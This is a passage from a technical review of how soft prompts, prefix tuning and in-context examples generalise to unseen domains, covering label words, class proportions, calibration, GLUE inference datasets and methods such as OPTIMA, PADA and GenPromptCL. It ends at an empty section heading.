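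For example, suppose that the label words for entailment and its absence can be either "Clearly" and "Yet" or "Rather" and "Alas". For the same text and prompt, the model might give "Clearly" a probability of 0.03 and "Yet" 0.01, so the probability of entailment is 0.75 with the first pair. If it gives "Rather" 0.001 and "Alas" 0.003, the probability of entailment is 0.25 with the second pair, and the prediction changes.

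Su and colleagues tested whether label words explain why prompts fail on different types of task. On RoBERTa-base, they replaced all the label words with numbers, so that sentiment and inference prompts had the same possible outputs. Transfer between task types generally did not improve. However, the same number could still have different meanings, since "1" could stand for positive sentiment in one dataset and entailment in another. The experiment is also less informative about transfer within one task, where the datasets already shared most of their label words.

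Measured accuracy also depends on how a study obtains the model's answer. Su and colleagues compared the probabilities of the allowed label words, so every prediction was a valid class. Lester and colleagues let T5 write its answer. With T5 models pretrained only to fill in missing stretches of text, three of the five sizes worked badly. On many tasks, the mid-sized models never learned to write a valid class name and scored 0%, because they copied part of the input or wrote nothing. Extra pretraining on ordinary text continuation fixed this. Counting invalid answers separately in a transfer test would show whether the model misjudged the text or only gave its answer in the wrong form.

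### Class proportions and calibration

Accuracy can change with the class proportions even if a prompt recognises each class as well in one domain as in the other. For example, a prompt that correctly labels 90% of positive reviews and 60% of negative ones will be less accurate in a domain with a higher share of negative reviews.

| Positive reviews in the test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84% |
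| 50% | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75% |
| 20% | 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66% |

Moving from balanced reviews to mostly negative ones would produce a source-target drop of 9 points here, while moving to mostly positive ones would produce a 9-point gain.

Lester and colleagues' paraphrase tests offer a real case, because the two datasets have very different proportions of equivalent pairs. The paper doesn't report how often each model predicted "equivalent", but the scores allow an estimate. If *e* is the error rate, the share of all pairs that are equivalent and that the model labels correctly is

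$$TP = \frac{F_1\,e}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

Subtracting *TP* from the true share of equivalent pairs gives the share the model missed. The remaining errors are false alarms, and adding their share to *TP* gives the share of pairs that the model labels as equivalent. The results are approximate because the published scores are averages over three runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Equivalent in training data | Equivalent in test data | Predicted, prompt tuning | Predicted, full fine-tuning |
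|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News pairs (MRPC) | Quora pairs (QQP) | 67.4% | 36.8% | 44% | 49% |
| Quora pairs (QQP) | News pairs (MRPC) | 36.9% | 68.4% | 83% | 75% |

In both rows, the prompt led the model to predict "equivalent" too often, by a wider margin in the second. The class proportions of the training data could explain the first row, where most training pairs were equivalent, but not the second, where most of the Quora training pairs were not. A likelier reason for the second result is that the news pairs share more words or meaning than typical Quora pairs, so even non-equivalent ones look like duplicates.

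This matters for attempts to correct the predictions. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the texts it gives a 30% chance of being positive are in fact positive. If a model is calibrated on the source and only the class proportions change, multiplying its odds by the target's class odds and dividing by the source's corrects them. Going from balanced reviews to 80% positive multiplies the odds by 4, so a 30% chance of being positive becomes 63%.

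The same correction would multiply the odds of "equivalent" by about 3.7 for transfer from Quora to news pairs. The model already predicts "equivalent" too often on the news pairs, so the correction would probably make that bias worse. It also requires the target's class proportions, which a user without target data may not know.

Accuracy and F1 depend only on which label ranks first, so the transfer results from Li, Su and Lester and colleagues can't show whether the probabilities were calibrated. One prompt might rank camera reviews correctly from most negative to most positive but put the boundary between negative and positive in the wrong place. Another might rank them almost at random. Both could have the same accuracy, but moving the boundary would help only the first prompt.

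### Three different questions called inference

QNLI, RTE and WNLI come from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of language-understanding tests. The paper converted existing datasets so that each example is a pair of texts labelled "entailment" or "not entailment". The examples below, from Hugging Face's *GLUE* page, show how much the questions behind these labels differ.

| Dataset | First text | Second text | What the model must decide | Answer |
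|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | "When did the third Digimon series begin?" | A sentence about the darker tone of *Digimon Tamers* | Does the sentence answer the question? | No |
| RTE | "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." | The same headline without "No" and "Yet" | Does the second text follow from the first? | No |
| WNLI | Someone pushes a pin into a carrot and, after removing the pin, notes that "it had a hole" | "The carrot had a hole." | Does "it" refer to the carrot? | Yes |

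A prompt trained on QNLI can succeed by getting the model to look for a date after a question that begins with "when". That doesn't help the model decide whether the pin or the carrot has a hole. The model can solve the RTE example just by noticing the word "No", but this doesn't help with the other two examples. So when Li and colleagues train on two of these datasets and test on the third, they change the task as well as the domain. Transfer between MNLI and SNLI is a better test of a change in domain because the task stays the same.

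Wang and colleagues warn that WNLI's training and development sets also sometimes share a second sentence but give it opposite labels. In an invented example, "Anna envied Beth because she was successful" entails "Beth was successful". If "because" becomes "although", "she" most naturally refers to Anna, so the entailment no longer holds. A model that memorises the label of "Beth was successful" from one pair in the training set will be wrong on the other pair in the development set.

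This may affect Li and colleagues' results slightly. They list about 700 test examples for WNLI, but the public version has 635 training, 71 validation and 146 test examples. They may have combined the training and validation sets, which would give 706. If each of 32 training examples had one reversed counterpart among those 706, and the prompt got all of them wrong instead of half, accuracy would fall by about 2 points. The prompts trained on QNLI and RTE, which scored 41.2% on WNLI, would not be affected because they had not seen any WNLI examples.

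That score is oddly low. Always answering "entailment" would score 35% on the official WNLI test set, where 65% of the pairs are not entailments. But it would score close to 50% if most of Li and colleagues' test data came from the training set, which is balanced. The labels may also have been mixed up, because the public files use 0 for entailment in QNLI and RTE but for non-entailment in WNLI. Nothing indicates that this happened, and a count of predictions for each class would help to rule it out.

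Pronoun questions like these are also hard for small models when no transfer is involved. Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on WSC, a related dataset, and tested it on 104 examples, of which 63.5% have the answer "false". Full fine-tuning, adapters and LoRA all scored exactly 63.5% in all 20 runs, as they would by always answering "false". Prefix tuning averaged 58.7%. Lester and colleagues averaged 95.8% on WSC with prompts for T5-XXL, but they changed the task so that the model had to write the noun the pronoun refers to. Near-chance accuracy on WNLI with RoBERTa-large may therefore reflect the limits of the model or the small training sample more than a failure to transfer.

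### Control runs that would separate the causes

Each of these explanations predicts a different result if a researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest of the experiment fixed.

| Possible cause | Control run | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training | Keep the same 64 examples, but increase the learning rate and the number of updates | Accuracy rises on both source and target |
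| Too few examples | Keep the settings and the number of updates, but train on 64, 640 and 6,400 examples | Accuracy rises with the number of examples |
| Failed runs | Report source accuracy for every seed, and calculate the loss again using only runs that learned the source task | The transfer loss changes substantially |
| Label words | Train and test on SST-2, but replace "positive" and "negative" with "good" and "bad" at test time | Accuracy falls without a change of domain |
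| Class proportions | Resample the target test data to match the source proportions | The source-target drop shrinks |
| Misplaced boundary | Use target labels to find the best boundary between the classes, as a diagnosis only | Target accuracy rises sharply |
| Different tasks | Transfer between RTE and a two-class version of MNLI, instead of QNLI and WNLI | The prompt keeps more of its accuracy above chance |

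The training controls should come first, because a prompt that hasn't learned its source task can't show much about label words or domains. Each condition also needs enough runs with different seeds. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, as Li and colleagues' results for prompt tuning on CR suggest, a researcher needs about 25 runs per condition, rather than the ten they used, for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the usual 5% significance level.

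## Which training methods raise accuracy on unseen domains?

Several training methods raise accuracy on unseen domains, but usually by only 1 to 4 points. For a frozen model with no target data, one of the best-supported methods adds small perturbations to the source texts during training. It raised accuracy by about 2 points on average over eight transfers, and a version that also used unlabelled target text gained about 4. Some better-known methods also train the model's weights, so their results are evidence about domain shift but not about frozen models.

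### Pooling several source domains

The simplest method is to train one prompt on examples from several domains. Belanec and colleagues tried this with a frozen T5-base. They trained prompts on one or two datasets and tested them on another dataset left out of training. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Target | First source alone | Second source alone | Both pooled | Prompt changes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
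| SciTail (inference) | 70.4 (MNLI) | 57.7 (QNLI) | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| SNLI (inference) | 79.5 (MNLI) | 47.1 (QNLI) | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 88.0 (SST-2) | 90.0 (Yelp) | 90.8 | 90.1 |
| SST-5 (sentiment) | 94.0 (SST-2) | 88.6 (Yelp) | 93.7 | 89.9 |

Pooling the two sources did about as well as using the better one on every target, but rarely beat it by much. Someone with no labelled target data can't know that MNLI will transfer to SciTail much better than QNLI will, so pooling protects against choosing the worse source.

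The last column shows a way to combine sources without training again. Belanec and colleagues subtracted each prompt's starting values from its trained values, then added the differences for both sources to a starting prompt. This worked nearly as well as pooling except on SST-5. SST-5 and SST-2 come from the same collection of sentences, which gives SST-2 an unusual advantage as a source.

Wu and Shi (2022), in *Adversarial Soft Prompt Tuning for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, compared training on one category of Amazon reviews with training on three. They trained soft prompts together with all the weights of RoBERTa-base. Average accuracy was 92.5% with one source category and 92.9% with three. For kitchen goods, however, training on electronics alone gave 94.0%, while training on all three other categories gave 93.3%. The three-category runs had three times as many labelled reviews,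 so the small average gain may come from more data rather than more variety.

Some methods also try to make the model's features look the same in every source domain. In *PADA*, Ben-David, Oved and Reichart (2021) tested two of these on T5, again training all the weights. Both did worse than plain pooling on held-out MNLI genres. Pooling averaged an F1 of 78.3, compared with 75.0 for invariant risk minimisation and 72.4 for an adversarial method.

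### Wrong domain labels and a contrastive loss

GenPromptCL, the method that Li and colleagues introduced in *Learning Beyond Domains*, also aims for features that don't depend on the domain. It works as follows:

1. Add two written prompts to each source text, each with a gap. One gap is for the class and the other for the domain.
2. Train the model to fill the class gap correctly.
3. Replace the text's true domain with a wrong one chosen at random, and train the model to put that in the domain gap. A book review might get the label "kitchen".
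4. Compare every pair of texts in a batch, and train the model to give pairs with the same class similar representations and other pairs different ones.
5. Combine the three losses with weights that adjust automatically during training, and update all the weights of RoBERTa-base.

For step 4, a small extra layer turns each text's representation into a vector *O*ᵢ. The similarity of two texts is *s*ᵢⱼ = sigmoid(*O*ᵢ · *O*ⱼ), which lies between 0 and 1. With *y*ᵢⱼ = 1 for texts of the same class and 0 otherwise, the loss for a batch of *b* texts is

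$$L_{pcl} = -\frac{1}{b^2}\sum_{i,j}\big[\,y_{ij}\log s_{ij} + (1-y_{ij})\log(1-s_{ij})\,\big]$$

The table compares GenPromptCL with the best of nine rival methods on each test. Scores are macro-F1. The standard errors are approximate because each target had only three runs.

| Test | GenPromptCL | Best rival | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, held-out category | 92.04 | 91.85 | +0.19 (0.08) |
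| Rumours on Twitter, held-out news event | 78.18 | 75.47 | +2.71 (0.30) |
| MNLI, held-out genre | 81.74 | 80.89 | +0.85 (0.10) |
| MNLI to SNLI | 62.04 | 61.38 | +0.66 (0.24) |
| MNLI to SICK | 66.56 | 66.86 | −0.30 (0.96) |

The gains on rumours and MNLI genres are well above the variation between random seeds. On Amazon reviews, the gain is about two more correct answers per thousand reviews.

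Three of the competing methods probably scored low on MNLI because their training failed, rather than because they generalised poorly. They averaged between 18.8 and 30.8, while giving the same answer every time would score about 17. One of them, Jia and Zhang's prompt-based method, varied by about 30 points across runs on two genres.

Training with wrong domain labels rewards the model for recognising the domain. Li and colleagues argue that these labels force the model to rely on features that all domains share, but the loss doesn't clearly have this effect. With three source domains, a model that ignores the domain gives each one a probability of 1/3, for a loss of ln 3, or 1.10. A model that recognises book reviews can rule out "book" for them and split its probability equally between the other two domains, for a lower loss of ln 2, or 0.69.

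Tests that removed parts of the method also leave it unclear how it works. On Amazon reviews, the wrong labels alone added only 0.05 points and the contrastive loss alone did slightly worse, but together they added 0.58. Li and colleagues didn't run this comparison on rumours, where the method gained most.

### A separate prompt for each input

A fixed prompt has to work for every text, however different the texts are. PADA instead trains T5 to write a short text prompt for each input before classifying it. Ben-David and colleagues built it in four steps:

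1. For each source domain, collect words that are typical of it. A word qualifies only if it occurs at most 1.5 times as often in all the other source domains together as in its own.
2. For each training text, pick the five of these words whose embeddings are closest to words in the text.
3. Train T5 on two tasks, which are to write the domain's name and the five words, and to classify the text when given them.
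4. For a text from a new domain, let the model write a prompt and then use it to classify the text.

In one example, a model trained on reviews of restaurants, furniture, electronics and films receives an airline review about cold food and uncomfortable seats. The model generates "restaurants", "food" and "chair", which link the review to two of its training domains, restaurants and furniture.

The table compares PADA with simpler versions. Aspect prediction means marking the words in a review that name a feature of the product, such as "battery". All scores are F1 on held-out domains, and every version trains all of T5's weights.

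| Version | Rumours | MNLI | Aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling, no prompt | 65.8 | 78.3 | 38.7 |
| Prompt of random words from the source domains | 65.0 | 78.7 | 43.9 |
| Average over prompts that name each source domain | 66.8 | 78.8 | 35.9 |
| Writes a prompt, but classifies without it | 67.7 | 78.8 | 45.0 |
| PADA | 69.3 | 79.6 | 47.5 |

PADA did best on all three tasks. But more than half of its gain on the rumour and aspect tasks remained when the model classified without the prompt. Much of the benefit therefore comes from learning to generate the prompts rather than from classifying with them. Ben-David and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across runs, so the 1.3-point gain on MNLI is hard to judge.

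PADA also roughly halved the drop in score from source to target domains on rumours, from 17 points to 8.7. Its score on new events rose by only 3.5 points, so the rest of the reduction must come from lower scores on familiar events. By the paper's figures, PADA's F1 on its source domains was about 4.5 points below that of plain pooling.

*PT-MoE* (2025) tests a similar idea with a frozen model. A small trained router chooses among several continuous prompts for each input, and the prompts share some of their trained parameters. Average F1 across 12 question-answering datasets was 58.3, compared with 56.8 for ordinary prompt tuning. Scores rose on all six training datasets and on every held-out dataset except RACE. Because the average includes both groups, the 1.5-point gain doesn't measure transfer alone. Routing without shared parameters scored 56.3, slightly below ordinary prompt tuning.

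A network can also generate continuous prompts from the input, though researchers have done this mainly with models that match images and text. *Federated Domain Generalization with Domain-specific Soft Prompts Generation* (2025) describes the results of simple generators on unseen domains as unsatisfactory, because the generators depend heavily on how varied the training data are.

### Averaging several prompts

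Averaging the predictions of several prompts can cancel errors that differ between them. If three prompts are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If all three are wrong on the same reviews, the vote is still right only 70% of the time. Prompts trained on the same film reviews probably share many errors because they rely on the same misleading words.

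The measured effects of averaging are small. Ben-David and colleagues found that averaging over prompts that name each source domain raised F1 by 1.0 points on rumours and 0.5 on MNLI but lowered it by 2.8 on aspects. They also trained a separate T5 for each source domain and averaged the models' predictions. This scored lower than a single model trained on the pooled data (63.9 vs. 65.8 on rumours and 76.5 vs. 78.3 on MNLI), possibly because each separate model had less training data. No study appears to have tested averaging on unseen domains using continuous prompts with a frozen model.

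### Better starting prompts

With few examples, a prompt's accuracy depends heavily on its starting values. Pan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Self-supervised Meta-Prompt Learning with Meta-Gradient Regularization for Few-shot Generalization*, also found that accuracy can fall late in few-shot prompt tuning, which they attribute to overfitting. Their method, SUPMER, keeps T5 frozen and prepares a starting prompt using only unlabelled text:

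1. Group sentences from a large collection by similarity, and build practice tasks from them, such as deciding whether two sentences come from the same group.
2. Split each task's examples into two sets, and mix examples from another task into the second set so that the two sets differ.
3. Update the prompt on the first set, after passing the gradient through a trained function ψ.
4. Measure the loss on the second set, and change both the starting prompt and ψ to lower it.

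For a real task, training begins with the resulting prompt and uses the same function ψ. A first-order approximation shows why this might help with new domains. With θ for the starting prompt, α for the learning rate, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ for the gradients on the two sets, the loss on the second set after one update is

$$L_2\big(\theta - \alpha\,\psi(g_1)\big) \approx L_2(\theta) - \alpha\, g_2\cdot\psi(g_1)$$

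The loss is lower when ψ(*g*₁) points in a similar direction to *g*₂. Suppose *g*₁ is (1, 2) and *g*₂ is (1, −2). Their dot product is 1 − 4 = −3, so an ordinary update on the first set raises the loss on the second. If ψ removes the second component of *g*₁, the dot product becomes 1 and the update lowers the loss on both sets. Experiments are needed to show whether a function learned from mixed practice tasks also removes the differences between film and camera reviews. Pan and colleagues report that their method generalises better across domains than other prompt-tuning methods.

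Training a prompt first on a related labelled dataset prepares it better than pretraining it on unlabelled text. In tests reported in *Improving the Sample Efficiency of Prompt Tuning with Domain Adaptation* (Guo, Li and Yu, 2022), a prompt pretrained on unlabelled text to judge whether sentences follow each other scored 34% on MNLI after further training on eight examples per class, which is about the accuracy of guessing. A prompt first trained on the labelled dataset SNLI reached 74% with the same number of MNLI examples, although it used a smaller T5 model.

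### Perturbing the source texts

Guo and colleagues' main experiments give the clearest comparison of methods for a frozen model. They trained a prompt of 100 vectors for T5-large and tested eight transfers between datasets. One method, FreeLB, needs no target data. For each source text, it finds a small vector δ that raises the loss as much as possible when added to the text's embeddings. It then trains the prompt to give the right answer both with and without δ. A prompt that relies on a fragile detail of the source texts should give wrong answers when δ is added, so training moves it towards more stable rules.

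Guo and colleagues' own method, OPTIMA, uses unlabelled target texts to choose more relevant perturbations. It repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled source texts and a batch of unlabelled target texts.
2. For each source text, find a δ that changes the model's prediction a lot and also makes the text look like target text to a small classifier, called a discriminator.
3. Update the prompt so that the prediction is right for the original text and changes little when δ is added.
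4. Update the discriminator so that it separates source from target texts better.

Writing *f*(*x*) for the model's predicted probabilities, step 2 solves

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big) - \log P(\text{source}\mid x+\delta)$$

The first term measures how much the prediction changes, and the second is large when the discriminator classifies the text as not from the source. The limit ε keeps δ small. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and the discriminator is needed only for training.

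The table also includes DANN, an adversarial method that trains the prompt directly to make source and target texts indistinguishable. Each figure is the accuracy on target texts after training without target labels, averaged over three runs. CB is a very small natural language inference dataset.

| Transfer | Ordinary prompt | FreeLB | OPTIMA | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News pairs (MRPC) to Quora pairs (QQP) | 60.9 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 63.9 |
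| Quora pairs to news pairs | 65.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 63.6 |
| MNLI to SNLI | 79.2 | 81.8 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| MNLI to SICK | 51.8 | 52.2 | 55.2 | 61.9 |
| MNLI to CB | 63.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 59.8 |
| SNLI to MNLI | 75.6 | 77.5 | 79.1 | 70.3 |
| SNLI to SICK | 52.7 | 52.9 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| SNLI to CB | 47.6 | 47.5 | 49.4 | 42.3 |
| Average | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 60.7 |

OPTIMA's gain over the ordinary prompt is more than twice its standard error in five of the eight transfers. FreeLB's gain is more than twice its standard error only in the two transfers between MNLI and SNLI. The results on CB are especially imprecise because its test set has 56 examples, so each one changes accuracy by 1.8 points.

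OPTIMA's two largest gains were on the Quora and news pairs, where the ordinary prompt was less accurate than always giving the more common answer. OPTIMA beat that baseline by only 6 points on the Quora pairs and 3 on the news pairs.

The transfers between MNLI and SNLI are more informative, because all the prompts learned something useful. An ordinary prompt scored 83.4% on MNLI when trained on MNLI, and 7.8 points less when trained on SNLI. FreeLB recovered about a quarter of that loss and OPTIMA almost half. Part of these gains comes from better training in general, since FreeLB also raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.4 points when the prompt was trained and tested on the same dataset, either MNLI or SNLI.

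### Adversarial training

DANN did worse than the ordinary prompt in six of the eight transfers, despite having the same unlabelled target texts as OPTIMA, but it gained 10 points in the transfer from MNLI to SICK. Guo and colleagues suspect that a prompt of about 100,000 numbers is too small to both classify texts well and hide their domain. OPTIMA avoids this conflict by using the perturbations to hide the domain.

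Adversarial training worked better for Wu and Shi, who also updated the model's weights. They used a separate soft prompt for each domain and thousands of unlabelled reviews from the target domain. For each source domain, they trained a discriminator to distinguish source reviews from target reviews using the model's representation of the masked token, and they trained the model and the prompts to make this harder.

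| Method (RoBERTa-base, all weights trained) | One source | Three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no prompt | 88.3 | 89.7 |
| Written prompt | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| Soft prompts | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| Soft prompts with adversarial training | 93.1 | 93.8 |

Adversarial training added 0.7 to 0.8 points, much less than switching from ordinary fine-tuning to a prompt did. Wu and Shi averaged results over five splits of the data but did not report the spread. They also chose checkpoints using a development set that contained 20% of the examples in each domain. If those domains included the target domain, its labels affected the choice and the scores are somewhat too high.

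### Updating the prompt at test time

Most recent work on adapting prompts to new domains updates the prompts while the model is in use. These methods keep the model frozen and train the prompt on each unlabelled test input, so they are a form of domain adaptation.

*DynaPrompt* (2025) studies prompts that are updated on each test input to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The main difficulty is that resetting the prompt after each input discards what was learned from earlier ones, while keeping the changes lets errors build up until the prompt stops working. For example, if training rewards confident predictions, a wrong prediction moves the prompt towards the same mistake, and the next input starts from that altered prompt. DynaPrompt keeps a collection of prompts, selects relevant ones for each input, and adds or deletes prompts during testing.

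*Test-Time Prompt-Agnostic Decomposition* (2026) instead stabilises the updates that existing methods make. It shrinks updates when recent ones have been growing, and filters out changes that swing back and forth. Across 15 datasets, it improved ten methods, by 3% to 8% for visual prompts and by over 2% for text prompts. The baselines already update the prompt, so these gains don't show how much updating helps compared with a fixed prompt. They also don't show whether it would help a sentiment prompt.

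*Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a frozen model without trained vectors. The model compares its better and worse attempts at earlier problems, writes rules based on the differences, and retrieves relevant rules for new problems. This method beat both the unassisted model and other test-time methods on reasoning tasks.

### A few labelled target examples

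A few target labels can help more than unlabelled text. Guo and colleagues started with prompts trained on a source dataset, trained them further on eight target examples per class, and used another eight per class to choose a checkpoint. This raised the ordinary prompt's average accuracy over the eight transfers by 7.4 points, almost twice OPTIMA's gain without target labels.

Nearly all of the improvement came from three transfers. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 72.9% from MNLI to SICK, by 17 points from SNLI to SICK, and by 14 points from SNLI to CB. The extra training slightly lowered accuracy between MNLI and SNLI. Such a large rise from so few examples suggests that the extra training mainly taught the prompts how SICK and CB use their labels. Guo and colleagues found one sign of this difference in labeling, which is that SNLI's neutral pairs are worded more like CB's entailment pairs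 than like CB's neutral pairs. Matching the input texts of two domains can't correct a difference in how they use labels.

The starting prompt still matters when labels are available. When Belanec and colleagues tuned prompts for T5-base on 100 SciTail examples, F1 reached 75.6 from a random starting prompt and 87.8 from one trained on MNLI. On IMDB the benefit was only about 1 point. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* by Li and colleagues describes SPoT, a method that chooses the starting prompt automatically. SPoT briefly trains a prompt on the target task, compares that prompt with early versions of many source prompts, and starts from the final version of the most similar one.

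*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* uses a few labels to train very short prompts for a newer frozen model. On a set of specialised image domains, these prompts matched the best LoRA setting with less than 1/20,000 as many trained parameters. This result depended on placing the tokens where image information enters the language model, and on starting values that left the prompt's meaning unchanged.

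### Gains, target data and causes

The gains below come from different baselines, tasks and measures, so comparing their sizes doesn't show which method is best. The causes of lower accuracy given for each method are the ones it is designed to address.

| Method | What training changes | Target data | Gain in points | Cause addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling two sources (Belanec and colleagues) | Prompt | None | −0.3 to +0.8 over the better source | Reliance on one unsuitable source |
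| Concentration loss (Li and colleagues, 2024) | Prompt | None | +1.0 to +1.8 | Weak or unsteady attention to the prompt |
| FreeLB (Guo and colleagues) | Prompt | None | +1.9 | Overfitting to source texts |
| *PT-MoE* | Prompts and router | None | +1.5, including familiar datasets | One prompt for unlike inputs |
| PADA (Ben-David and colleagues) | All weights | None | +1.3 on MNLI, +3.5 on rumours | One prompt for unlike inputs |
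| GenPromptCL (*Learning Beyond Domains*) | All weights | None | +0.2 to +2.7 over the best rival | Features specific to one domain |
| OPTIMA (Guo and colleagues) | Prompt | Unlabelled | +3.9 | Overfitting and different input texts |
| Adversarial soft prompts (Wu and Shi) | Prompts and all weights | Unlabelled | +0.7 to +0.8 | Different input texts |
| Further training (Guo and colleagues) | Prompt | 16 labels per class | +7.4 | Different use of labels |

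Many of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs. In the transfer from news pairs to Quora pairs, the ordinary prompt's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If two methods each vary this much and have three runs each, their average accuracies must differ by about 7.5 points for the difference to be twice its standard error.

Reducing variation between training runs is useful in itself, because most users train a prompt once and can't check it on the target domain. Across Guo and colleagues' eight transfers, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.7 points for ordinary prompts, 2.1 with FreeLB and 1.3 with OPTIMA.

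## Do written prompts and in-context examples transfer better?

Text prompts and worked examples often keep more of their accuracy on new datasets than continuous prompts do. Part of the difference comes from weak training of the continuous prompts, and the difference nearly disappears in some larger models. Text prompts that an algorithm has tuned on labelled data can also transfer badly. In one test with GPT-3.5, scores fell by up to 10.6 points when a prompt tuned on one set of customer reviews was used on another.

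### The comparison on RoBERTa-large

Li and colleagues compared the three kinds of continuous prompt with five kinds of text prompt, using the same frozen model and the same six datasets:

- **Hand-written prompts** come from a public collection, and each input gets one at random.
- **Worked examples** are labelled training texts, chosen at random and placed in the input. This is in-context learning.
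- **GrIPS** edits a basic prompt by deleting, swapping or replacing phrases.
- **RLPrompt** uses reinforcement learning to train a generator that writes one prompt for the whole task.
- **DP₂O** starts with a set of in-context prompts that GPT-4 wrote, and trains a selector to pick one for each input.

The table gives average accuracy on unseen datasets with each method's ordinary training. The transfer loss is an average over all six datasets.

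| Method | Sentiment | Inference | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 65.1 | 46.9 | 6.66 |
| Prefix tuning | 74.9 | 50.7 | 6.93 |
| P-tuning v2 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 6.29 |
| Hand-written prompts | 53.1 | 48.0 | 3.22 |
| Worked examples | 83.1 | 53.8 | 1.65 |
| GrIPS | 83.2 | 53.6 | Not reported |
| RLPrompt | 87.1 | 53.7 | Not reported |
| DP₂O | 88.8 | 56.5 | 1.44 |

When Li and colleagues added their attention-based objective, the best text method averaged 73.88% over the six unseen datasets, and the best continuous prompt averaged 64.61%. The difference is about 9 points with or without the objective.

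The advantage of worked examples over continuous prompts is clearest on CR, which contains product reviews, while both source datasets contain film reviews. Accuracy on CR fell by only 1.2 points with worked examples, compared with 11 to 12 points with continuous prompts.

Transfer accounts for only part of the difference in accuracy. Worked examples beat prompt tuning by 18 points on unseen sentiment datasets, but they already led by 10.5 points when both methods used examples from the target dataset. Prefix tuning, which gives a fairer comparison, trailed worked examples by 2.6 points with target examples and by 8.2 points without them.

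Continuous prompts might outperform text prompts if they were better trained. Su and colleagues' continuous prompt scored 96.1% on SST-2 after training on the full training set, while DP₂O scored 93.6% after few-shot training on the same dataset. We therefore can't tell from Li and colleagues' comparison how text prompts would perform against well-trained continuous ones on a new domain.

Worked examples' lead over prefix tuning also shrank in larger models. On the multiple-choice questions, it was 1.5 points with Llama 2, 1.6 with Vicuna and less than 0.1 with Alpaca, all of which have 7 billion weights.

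### Do words guide the model more precisely?

Li and colleagues suggest that real words give the model precise guidance that it can easily connect with the task. Only the training loss shapes a continuous prompt, so the prompt may overfit the source domain.

Their results show that writing a prompt entirely in ordinary language is not enough to make it work well. Hand-written prompts did worst on sentiment, at 3 points above guessing. These prompts were not trained on the task, and RoBERTa was pretrained to fill gaps rather than to follow instructions.

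A text prompt does not have to make sense to a reader. In the pilot, RLPrompt produced "AgentMediaGradeOfficials Grade" from one training set and "absoluteliterally absolute downright downright" from the other. The first scored 84.9% on the MR film reviews. The second scored 63.2%, although it contains words that often come before a judgement.

DP₂O's success may have other causes. GPT-4 is a much stronger model than RoBERTa-large, and its prompts may contain useful knowledge about sentiment. The selector can also give different inputs different prompts, whereas a continuous prompt stays the same for every input. It would help to run two controls, one that chooses at random from GPT-4's prompts and one that trains a selector to choose among several continuous prompts.

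Overfitting is also a doubtful explanation for plain prompt tuning's results. Its learning rate was very low, and its inference scores were near chance even with target data, which suggests underfitting.

### In-context learning in question answering

Awadalla and colleagues found a similar advantage in question-answering models. Some models used worked examples, and others answered zero-shot, given only the passage and the question. Both groups had clearly higher effective robustness than models trained with gradients.

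In-context models were not more accurate overall than fully fine-tuned models. The best fully fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, and about the same on the 15 other datasets.

A zero-shot model has an advantage on this measure because it has not been trained on SQuAD, so SQuAD is as new to it as the other datasets. Training on SQuAD usually raises the SQuAD score more than the others, which widens the gap between them. Prefix tuning freezes the pretrained weights but showed no clear robustness advantage over full fine-tuning, which suggests that training on the source dataset matters more than whether the weights change.

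Tests with different amounts of training data fit this explanation. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples, more examples improved the SQuAD score but lowered effective robustness. Because fine-tuning changed the models' weights, the result doesn't show that putting more worked examples in the input would have the same effect.

On SearchQA, however, which pairs quiz questions with search results, only GPT-J and OPT-175B among the zero-shot and in-context models were more robust than models using other methods. The models ranged from 11 million to 175 billion weights, so differences in size and pretraining may explain part of the overall result.

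### Comparisons with matched models and data

Studies that control for such differences have less consistent results. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods using the same models, with 125 million to 30 billion weights, and the same number of examples. They found that fine-tuned models can also generalise well to challenge datasets. They suggest that the experimental setup may explain some of the weakness that others had attributed to fine-tuning.

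Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same information and found that in-context learning can generalise more flexibly. One test was reversing facts, such as naming Ben as Anna's pupil after learning that Anna is Ben's teacher. Fine-tuned models could do this in some cases. Reversing a fact is a different problem from classifying reviews of an unfamiliar product, so the result may not apply to domain shift.

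*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on MNLI and argues that natural-language datasets make it hard to say which examples are out of distribution. It therefore relies mainly on artificial languages, where the researchers can define this exactly.

In-context learning also needs a model that can use the examples. Raja and Vats (2025) tested three small GPT-2 models on IMDB film reviews in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*. With five worked examples, accuracy was between 48.5% and 53.5%, about the same as guessing. Fine-tuning reached 82% to 87%. When in-context accuracy is that low, a small drop on a new domain would not show that the examples transfer well.

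### Searched text prompts on new datasets

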